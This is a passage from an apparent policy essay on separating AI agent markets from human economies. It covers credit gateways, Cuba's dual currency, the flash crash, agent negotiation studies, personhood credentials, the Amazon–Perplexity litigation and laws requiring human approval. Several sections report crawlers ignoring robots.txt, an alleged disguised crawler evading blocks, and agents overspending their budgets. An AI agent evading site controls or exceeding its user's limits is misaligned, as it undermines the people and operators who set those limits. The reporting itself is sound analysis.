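Owners could also avoid the gateway by trading credits for dollars privately. For example, one owner's agent pays another's 1,300 credits for a worthless data file, and the second owner pays the first $1,000 outside the market for "consulting". The gateway has no record of either payment. To catch them, an investigator would have to notice that the file was worthless and connect its sale with a bank transfer between two people who may never have dealt with each other before.

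The government could auction the withdrawal rights. Their price would rise until buying them was no longer a bargain, and the profit would go to the state instead of to people with connections. But owners could still swap credits for dollars privately, so more money would leave than the limit allows. The government could also let the gateway's exchange rate move freely, which would close the gap but expose everyone who holds credits to sudden changes in their value.

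Tomašev and colleagues note that some designers of community currencies, which towns and other groups issue to encourage local trade, would allow little or no exchange into ordinary money. Such limits suit a currency used to reward volunteers much better than one used by a firm that has to pay for electricity in dollars.

### Cuba's two pesos

Cuba tried to keep two parts of its economy apart with separate currencies. In 1994, it introduced a convertible peso, worth about one US dollar, alongside the ordinary peso, which the state used to pay most wages. Tourist services and many imported goods were priced in convertible pesos. For most of the time that both currencies circulated, households paid about 24 or 25 ordinary pesos for one convertible peso, but state companies kept their books as if the two were worth the same.

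Having two exchange rates made it hard for companies to know what anything cost. Suppose a state hotel needed a table. An imported one cost $100, which the hotel recorded as 100 pesos. A local carpenter wanted 500 pesos, or about $21 at the household rate. On paper, the import cost a fifth as much as the local table, but it really cost nearly five times as much. Exporters lost out because $100 earned abroad counted as only 100 pesos to spend on local wages and supplies.

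The barrier also failed to keep workers in state jobs. In the late 2010s, an average state salary was worth roughly $30 a month, and a waiter could earn that from tourists in a few days. Some doctors and teachers left to drive taxis or rent out rooms. The same could happen around an agent market. Tomašev and colleagues expect that groups of agents may hire people for narrow jobs, especially physical ones. If those jobs paid $60 an hour and the town's school paid $20, the school would lose teachers even if it used no AI in its classrooms.

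Removing the barrier was painful as well. Cuba abolished the convertible peso on 1 January 2021 and set a single rate of 24 pesos to the dollar. For state companies, the recorded cost of a $100 import rose overnight from 100 pesos to 2,400. Official consumer prices rose by about 77% that year, and by August 2022 the state was buying dollars from the public at 120 pesos. The pandemic, US sanctions and money printing also contributed. But after 26 years, many companies had come to depend on the artificial rate, and the government couldn't correct it without hurting them.

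The comparison with Cuba is limited because Cuba's problems came largely from running two official exchange rates at once. A gateway with one rate for everyone would avoid the confusion this caused, but it wouldn't stop workers from leaving for better-paid work, as they did in Cuba because of the difference in pay.

### Pausing a market that moves too fast

A gateway can slow money moving into or out of a market, but the market can still collapse from the inside within minutes. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The main share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by staff of the US securities and futures regulators.

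*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studies the market where the crash began, which trades E-minis, contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' report, which the paper quotes, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price, so it sold faster when other traders bought and sold more, even in a panic.

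By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their level before the sudden drop.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no sales went through. The exchange then reopened with an auction that set one starting price from all the waiting orders. The pause gave buyers time to respond, and the auction matched them with sellers all at once instead of letting each sale push the price lower.

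The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were already rising (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*), so the recovery didn't happen simply because the seller stopped. That makes the pause a more convincing explanation, but one crash can't prove it, and buyers might have come back at those prices anyway.

The fast trading programs behaved during the crash much as they had before it. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which had done about a third of all trading on the previous three days. These accounts normally bought and sold within moments and held very little. The link between their trades and price changes was the same during the crash as on those earlier days. They had made the market look much deeper than it was. Together with slower traders of a similar kind, they never held more than 6,000 contracts,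 while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

This is a problem for any plan that relies on approving agents one at a time. A test of these programs on 5 May would probably have found nothing wrong with them. A thousand agents could each pass a safety test and still fail together if they all tried to sell to one another.

The pause also stopped only one market, and many individual shares kept falling as the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors. Over 98% of shares still changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to FOW. But a pause in one agent market could similarly leave damage spreading through connected markets.

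People then repaired some of the harm by hand. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more out of line, which affected 286 securities, as the SEC's chairman later testified. Share sales are fairly easy to cancel because doing so mostly means correcting records. A transaction may be impossible to reverse if an agent has already used the computing time it bought, or told a haulier to dump a load of food.

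*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes restricting trading in stages. If trading suddenly speeds up, or a group of agents takes an unusual share of resources, the system could first slow the agents involved or charge them more. In an emergency, it could stop all nonessential activity. Trading would resume once someone had worked out what went wrong and, if necessary, contained it.

That could take far longer than five seconds. An advisory committee set up after the flash crash thought the exchange's pause had worked well but might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). Finding out whether attackers have hijacked a thousand agents could take days. The longer people expect a pause to last, the more they need to be able to manage without the agents. If the town's pharmacy orders its medicine through the market, the pharmacy has to count as essential or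 keep another way to order.

Another option is a tiny tax on each trade between agents, which would discourage them from flooding the market with offers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this but note that it has downsides. A one-cent tax would hardly matter on a $200 purchase, but it would add 20% to the average blockchain payment of five cents. It might stop an agent from sending a million useless offers, but it might also stop the agent from buying useful data for two cents.

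### Trading in batches

Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, so being slightly faster than everyone else can be very profitable. Suppose an agent offers 100 hours of computing at 10 credits an hour. A data centre fails elsewhere, and both the seller and another agent know the hours are now worth 12 credits each. The seller tries to withdraw its offer, but the other agent's order arrives a millionth of a second earlier. That agent buys all the hours at 10 and can resell them for a profit of 200 credits, only because its order arrived first.

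Kirilenko and colleagues found signs that high-frequency traders were buying at prices that slower traders hadn't updated in time. In the days before the flash crash, when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in a given second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes removing this advantage by making exchanges trade in batches. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then fill all matching orders at a single price.

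In the computing example, the seller now has until the end of the period to withdraw. If it misses the deadline, the other agents that heard the news have to bid against one another. An agent that offers 10 loses to one that offers 11, so the price rises towards 12. The seller receives most of the gain, and the fastest agent gets nothing for being first. Being a millionth of a second faster would help only if the news came in the last millionth of a second before the deadline, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening if periods last a tenth of a second.

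Sellers would also have less to fear from leaving large offers open. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that this would make markets deeper and therefore less prone to small flash crashes. Batching might have helped in the 2010 flash crash, but probably not enough. The main problem that day was that one fund wanted to sell far more than the usual buyers would hold, and batching doesn't give those buyers more money.

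Batches of a tenth of a second would also not bring people back into the market, since nobody can read an offer that quickly. They would remove only the advantage of speed, so an agent that is better at predicting prices or negotiating would still beat a weaker one.

Longer batches could still be useful at the gateway. If it exchanged credits for dollars once a day at a single price, staff would have hours to look for unusual orders, and nobody would gain by ordering first. The rate could also adjust daily, so a gap like the one between 1.0 and 1.3 would be less likely to build up. The baker would have to wait until the next day for her credits, which seems a minor inconvenience since she needs accounts only once a year. But a delivery firm that buys computing power every minute would have to keep a larger stock of credits and would lose more in a crash.

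### Ring-fencing banks

Britain requires a similar barrier inside its largest banks. Since January 2019, they have had to keep everyday banking for households and small businesses in a separate company from most of their investment banking. The protected company, called a ring-fenced bank, takes deposits and handles payments. It can still do business with the rest of its group, but broadly on the terms it would offer an unrelated company and within limits on how much the group may owe it. If the investment bank fails, people should still be able to use their cards without interruption.

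The ring-fence is a limited crossing, like the gateway, but it separates companies instead of currencies. Everyone uses pounds, so there is no unofficial exchange rate to exploit. A similar rule for AI could let a bank run trading agents only in a company that can't use the bank's customer deposits. This would protect the town's savings from a crash in the agent market.

The costs are easier to estimate than those of a wall around a whole economy. The Independent Commission on Banking, which proposed the ring-fence in 2011, estimated that its reforms would cost British banks £4–7 billion a year before tax. That figure covers requirements to hold more capital as well as the ring-fence. The commission put the cost to the wider economy at roughly £1–3 billion a year and the average yearly cost of financial crises at about £40 billion. On those figures, the reforms would break even if they prevented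 2.5–7.5% of the damage from crises. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a crash among AI agents, so it is hard to say how much a similar barrier would be worth.

The ring-fence also took about eight years to go from proposal to operation. Agents' spending has already multiplied within weeks, although from a tiny base. A government that waits for agent markets to become dangerous before starting to separate them might finish much too late. Requiring separate companies and accounts would be cheaper while there is little to move.

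The government has already had to make exceptions. When Silicon Valley Bank's British arm was failing in March 2023, HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought it for £1, and the Treasury exempted the purchase from some of the rules so that HSBC could support the failing bank. That may well have been right, since it protected thousands of technology companies' deposits over a weekend. But it showed that a government may open a barrier in an emergency, when the risk of trouble spreading through it is greatest.

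Pressure to loosen the rules has also grown. In February 2025, the government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion of protected deposits to £35 billion and exempted banking groups that do little trading. That spring, the heads of four large banks asked it to abolish the ring-fence, and in July it announced a review of further reforms. No large British bank has failed since the rules took effect, so supporters of the ring-fence can't yet cite a crisis it has contained to justify the costs that banks report each year.

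## Keeping AI agents out of human marketplaces and data

A gateway can only control agents that trade in a market of their own. Agents that shop on ordinary websites with their owners' cards are already in the human market, so a barrier against them has to work site by site. A site's owner can refuse to let agents trade there, and can also refuse to let AI companies copy its pages, which they use to train models and answer questions.

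### Bargaining against a better agent

Most of the evidence on what people could lose by sharing a market with agents comes from simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products from a list of cars, electronics and homes. The buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could, and the seller had an estimate of the product's wholesale cost. They could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, and every product was negotiated at five different budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

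The stronger models generally won better terms. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and was very good at holding its price as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator overall. Selling the same products, GPT-4.1 made roughly 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. When Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, the larger versions did better as both buyers and sellers.

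The seller's agent affected prices much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points, or $26 on a $1,000 laptop. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points, or $149. So a shopper might gain little by paying for a better agent. A marketplace that kept out shoppers' agents but let merchants use theirs would leave the larger effect on prices in place. But no people took part in these negotiations, so the figures don't show how well a person would bargain against an agent.

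An agent can also cost its own user money. Some buyers' agents went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Agents with large budgets gave in sooner, despite their instructions. Someone who lets an agent spend up to $1,200 on the laptop may therefore pay more than someone who sets a $900 limit. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

An agent's speed may matter even more than its skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which customers' agents look for restaurants and contractors, question the businesses' agents, then order and pay. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

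If real agents behave the same way, a plumber who answers messages after work would lose most jobs to a rival whose agent replies within a second, even if the rival charges more and does worse work. The marketplace could fix this without excluding anyone by holding all offers until the evening and showing them in random order, much as an exchange that trades in batches removes the advantage of speed.

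The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that letting agents in would bring large gains soon. The best models came close to the best possible outcome only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew.

### Telling agents from people

A marketplace that wants only human customers has four main tools:

1. Its terms of use can forbid agents. This costs almost nothing and gives the site grounds to close an account or sue, but it doesn't physically stop anyone.
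2. It can ask agents to identify themselves with a cryptographic signature. The company behind an agent publishes one of a pair of keys and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the published one to check which company the agent belongs to.
3. It can look for agents that don't identify themselves, using signs such as the timing of clicks, the type of browser and the network address.
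4. It can require proof that a person stands behind each account.

Signatures work best for letting agents in. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, so a shop that wants the agent's business can accept them without worrying about impostors. But operators who expect a site to refuse their agents have good reason not to sign requests, so a site that wants to keep agents out needs a way to detect agents that don't sign.

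Detectors miss some agents and block some people. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day and agents make 1% of them. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people will stop 9,500 agents and 19,800 people, so about two in three of the visitors it turns away are human. Making the detector less sensitive would block fewer people but let in more agents.

### One credential per person

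Proof of personhood avoids guessing from behaviour. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, describe a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. It could work like this:

1. A government office or another trusted organisation checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It might examine a passport or meet the applicant face to face.
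2. It issues the credential, and the applicant keeps the secret part on their phone.
3. When the applicant joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and creates a pseudonym for that site alone.
4. The site learns that the account belongs to someone with a credential and can recognise the same person later, but it doesn't learn their name. The issuer can't see which sites they visit, and two sites can't link their accounts by comparing pseudonyms.

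Limiting each person to one credential keeps an agent's owner from collecting them in bulk. Suppose a concert hall sells 1,000 tickets, with a maximum of four per customer. A reseller whose software runs 200 accounts could buy 800 of them. With one credential per person, the reseller could buy only four. A reseller banned for cheating would also find it hard to return under a new name. Adler and colleagues would allow several issuers, so one person might hold a few credentials, but not hundreds.

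US law already forbids using software to get around limits on ticket sales. Congress passed the law in 2016, but the Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases only in 2021, against three brokers who it said had bought more than 150,000 tickets. A ban is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which accounts belong to the same buyer, a problem a credential would solve.

The credential doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using the account. A concertgoer could prove she is human and then let an agent buy her four tickets. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents. Credentials can therefore limit how many agents one person brings to a market, but they can't keep agents out.

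### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading court case on whether a website can refuse a customer's agent concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and place orders. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. A label on the assistant's requests would have let Amazon recognise and block them, but Perplexity declined to add one.

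Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for someone. Amazon also said that Comet covertly entered private customer accounts and put their security at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

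Both sides accepted that Comet's users had given it permission, so the question was whether it also needed Amazon's. A 2016 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, suggested that it did. The court held that a platform may shut out another company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

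On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's protected systems and destroy the data they had collected there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). She wrote that there was strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The appeals court put her order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

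On 4 August, the appeals court overturned the order. The main US anti-hacking law punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges decided the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, through their own computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an agent.

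For now, a customer's permission can be enough to protect an agent's maker from liability under this law even when a site has refused the agent access, at least if the agent works through the customer's own computer. The court said it wasn't creating a general rule for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon might therefore close the account of a customer who sends Comet to shop, although it would lose that customer's business.

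In his comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with one from 2007, which Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against a company that made software. As Goldman understands the facts, ticket brokers ran that software for themselves. He asks whether Amazon could win in a similar way.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers.

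At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, threw out part of the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Perplexity's servers contact Amazon when someone uses the assistant on a phone, the August reasoning might not protect the company there.

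### Which marketplaces admit agents

Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that it was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

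eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to forbid agents from placing orders without human review unless it has given permission. Other large sellers have been more welcoming. In January 2026, Google announced a shared standard for agents' purchases that it had developed with Walmart, Target, Etsy, Wayfair and the shop-software company Shopify.

Even the sites that refuse agents mostly want to choose which ones to admit. Amazon's rules keep out rivals' agents but don't reserve the marketplace for people, since Amazon has its own AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon is also planning a product database that would use data a crawler collects from other retailers' sites, according to etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026), which cites a report on an internal draft. Amazon hasn't decided whether or when to build the database.

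### Withholding data from AI companies

The town's accountants might also try to delay being replaced by AI. An AI firm can teach its systems bookkeeping partly from the guides and forum answers that accountants publish, so the accountants could block the firm's crawlers, the programs that automatically copy web pages, from reading that material.

The oldest way to keep AI agents out is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner doesn't want crawlers to visit. It dates from 1994 and is only a request. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that by 2024, restrictions added over about a year covered at least 5% of the text in C4, a large training dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources.

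Many crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, estimated that AI bots ignored it in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. The estimate covers sites that use TollBit, so it may not represent the whole web, and TollBit benefits if publishers are worried about scraping.

A site's server can also refuse to send pages to AI crawlers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, made blocking them the default for new customers in July 2025. A month later, it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to get around such blocks, which Perplexity disputed.

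Cloudflare also began testing payment per crawl. The site sets a price for each page, and a crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. The income depends on how often crawlers come back. At one cent a page, a trade magazine with 10,000 articles would earn $100 from an AI company that copied everything once. If the company checked every article daily for new information, the magazine would earn $36,500 a year.

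European Union law gives a refusal more force. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Owners can't stop research organisations from mining works for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

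Owners still have to opt out before a crawler arrives. Opting out later doesn't remove an article from a model that has already trained on it. An accountant may also have no practical way to opt out for a copy of her guide on somebody else's website.

### How agents and data get through

An agent that uses its owner's browser, account and home connection looks much like the owner to a website. Perplexity's court victory depended on this arrangement. A site can look for unusual behaviour, such as fast shopping, bulk buying or visits at 3 a.m., but people do these things too.

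AI agents can get personhood credentials because people can lend or sell them. If an agent can make $500 a month trading through a verified account, the agent's owner could pay someone $100 to use their credential, and both would gain. The one-per-person rule makes credentials scarce and therefore worth renting. Poorer people would probably be the first to accept. The issuer could demand a new face scan for each large purchase, but that would make the system less convenient and less private.

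Scrapers can collect a site's data from copies held elsewhere. Reddit has sued several companies, including Perplexity, alleging that they took its users' posts from Google's search results rather than from Reddit. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian defendant, argued that its service has legitimate uses and that it is based abroad, but a New York judge largely refused to let it out of the case (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). Courts can evidently reach some scrapers in other countries, but only after a site has identified them and paid for a lawsuit.

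AI companies can also buy a licence or use synthetic data, which a model generates for training. If nine accounting publishers refuse to sell and the tenth agrees, an AI firm may get most of what it needs. Synthetic data is especially useful for skills where software can check the answer, such as whether a set of accounts balances, but it can't provide news of last night's council meeting. So withholding data will probably protect a local newspaper better than it protects accountants.

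### What keeping agents out costs

The first harm is to privacy, because a site that tries to detect AI agents has to monitor how every visitor behaves. Using a well-designed personhood credential would reveal much less than uploading a passport to each shop, but it would protect privacy only if sites accepted it without also asking for a name.

Agents also create privacy risks. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser filed a class action in November 2026, alleging that the browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off the relevant setting (Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

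Some people would lose access altogether. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so they couldn't get a credential that required a passport or identity card. An issuer could scan their irises instead, as the company behind World ID does, but many people don't want to give a company that information. An issuer could also let existing members vouch for new ones, which would include more people but make it easier to get a second credential.

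A ban on shopping agents could deprive disabled customers of useful help. A blind customer may find a website slow or impossible to use with a screen reader, while an agent could compare the products and complete the form for her. A detector might also wrongly flag her as an agent, since assistive software can make clicks and typing look automated. An exemption for disabled customers would help, but they would have to prove a disability to every shop. It might be better to admit any agent that makes a few purchases for one verified person and block only bulk buying.

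The largest drawback of excluding agents may be weaker competition. Agents can compare prices across many shops and ignore advertising, which earned Amazon about $56 billion in 2024. Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to suppress competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity had an interest in saying so, but its appeal was also supported by independent groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The appeals court agreed that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", in an opinion quoted by MediaPost.

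If the law let every site ban any agents it chose, a dominant marketplace could keep its own assistant and exclude all the others. Shoppers would still deal with an AI system, but one that works for the marketplace. A government that wanted to protect human trade could instead let a site ban customers' agents only if the site also stops using agents to sell to customers. Amazon would then have to admit Comet or give up Alexa for Shopping, and it would probably admit Comet.

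## Jobs and decisions reserved by law for people

Unlike a gateway or a website's rules, a licensing law or a union contract might keep the town's shopkeepers' business for the local accountants even if the shopkeepers want the $20 accounts, because it reserves the work itself for people. Such rules come in four main kinds, which require very different amounts of human work.

| Rule | What it requires during the work | Examples |
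|---|---|---|
| Only a person may hold the licence | A licensed person answers for the work, but software may do much of it | Doctors and nurses in Delaware |
| A person must approve the result | Someone checks what the AI produced | Treatment plans in Illinois, AI-led firings in California |
| A person must be present | Someone is there for as long as the work takes | Therapy sessions in Illinois, self-driving test cars in New York |
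| A contract forbids replacement | The employer keeps to agreed staffing or pay, whatever machines it buys | Dockworkers on the US East Coast, Hollywood screenwriters |

### Licences that only people can hold

Delaware adopted the first kind of rule on 23 April 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026) bars the state from licensing any "nonhuman entity, including an agent powered by artificial intelligence" as a nurse or physician assistant, or certifying one to practise medicine. AI systems also can't use titles such as "Nurse", "Physician" or "Dr."

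The act adds no limit on what a licensed person may hand over to AI. Under this act alone, software could read a patient's test results, choose a drug and draft the letter, and a doctor could sign it. The bill's sponsor, Cindy Romer, said it "does not ban AI in healthcare" but ensures patients know who is treating them and who is accountable (Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026)).

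A similar rule would do little for the town's accountants. One of them could buy the AI firm's software and sign the accounts of all 500 businesses, which would take about 83 hours a year at ten minutes each. She would do very well, but most of the others would lose their customers.

### Decisions that a person must approve

Illinois limited AI in therapy in 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed therapist reviews and approves it. The act doesn't set a minimum time for the review. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

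California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate or can't support it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

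Suppose a warehouse's software ranks a packer last out of 200 and recommends firing him. Under California's "No Robo Bosses Act", a manager has to check this, but she can use the same data that produced the ranking. If his scanner was faulty, the data will agree with the ranking, and she may never find out unless she talks to him. The employer could also say that the ranking was only one factor. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies". But once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied with the act or didn't primarily rely on the system.

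The act reserves a decision for a person, but the warehouse can still replace its packers with robots. Another new law will require the warehouse to put the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement" on a mass layoff notice, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

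### How much a review costs and catches

Suppose an AI system reads a medical scan for $1, and a doctor who checks the reading costs $180 an hour, or $3 a minute. With a ten-minute review, each reading costs $31 in total. With a one-minute review it costs $4, but the doctor has time for little more than a glance. A hospital with 480 scans a day needs ten doctors working eight hours each for the longer review and one for the shorter.

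Making the AI cheaper would save little, because the ten-minute review would cost $30 even if the AI were free. The hospital can save a lot only by shortening the review, and a law that requires approval without specifying how thorough the review must be allows that.

The extra nine minutes are worth paying for if doctors use them to catch enough errors. Say the AI misreads 200 of 10,000 scans, and doctors catch 80% of the errors in ten minutes but only 20% in one. The longer review costs $270,000 more and catches another 120 errors, or $2,250 for each, which most patients would consider very good value.

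Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors, even when they have time to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced gave the correct rating 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

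Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases with a language model's advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who saw only sound advice scored 85% on average, while those who saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. In both experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than a product in normal use should be, and reviewers who almost never see an error may well be less alert.

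People who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found a growth that could become cancerous in 28% of colonoscopy patients before the clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 22% afterwards (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The patients differed between the two periods, so the tool may not explain the whole drop. But if the effect is real, an approval rule could keep doctors employed while they lose the skill to take over during an outage.

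Airport scanners sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to a real bag so that managers can see who notices. A hospital could similarly mix scans with known errors into each doctor's queue, and a law could require a minimum catch rate instead of a minimum review time. Regulators can't judge the quality of reviews by how often the reviewer agrees with the AI, because someone who approves everything without reading it agrees 100% of the time.

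### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is testing whether it can reduce human approval in stages. A 2024 law lets a state office suspend particular rules for companies testing AI services in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited legal trial. In January 2026, the office agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. State and federal law don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it wouldn't step in, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

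The patient names the medicine, and the AI checks the old prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new treatment or handle controlled substances. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
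2. The AI sends the renewal, and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI sends renewals, and doctors check a random sample.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described doctors approving each prescription in October, when the AI prescribing trial was still in its first phase.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the first doctor to review them agreed with about 66. For the other six or so, the first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary. The AI referred the remaining 28 to a doctor, and reviewers considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

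These figures are encouraging, but they come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review. They also measure agreement, which is an imperfect test. The two doctors' disagreements suggest that some of the AI's apparent mistakes were matters of judgement. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence yet that patients had benefited.

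In October, Utah went further and let an AI app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. A ten-minute review at $180 an hour would add $30 to each prescription, which is the price of about six months of the app.

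Doctors will check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. They will check those for the next 400 patients weekly, after the app has sent them, and then at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. To move to a new phase, the AI's prescriptions must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must catch every patient who shouldn't have the drug (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)).

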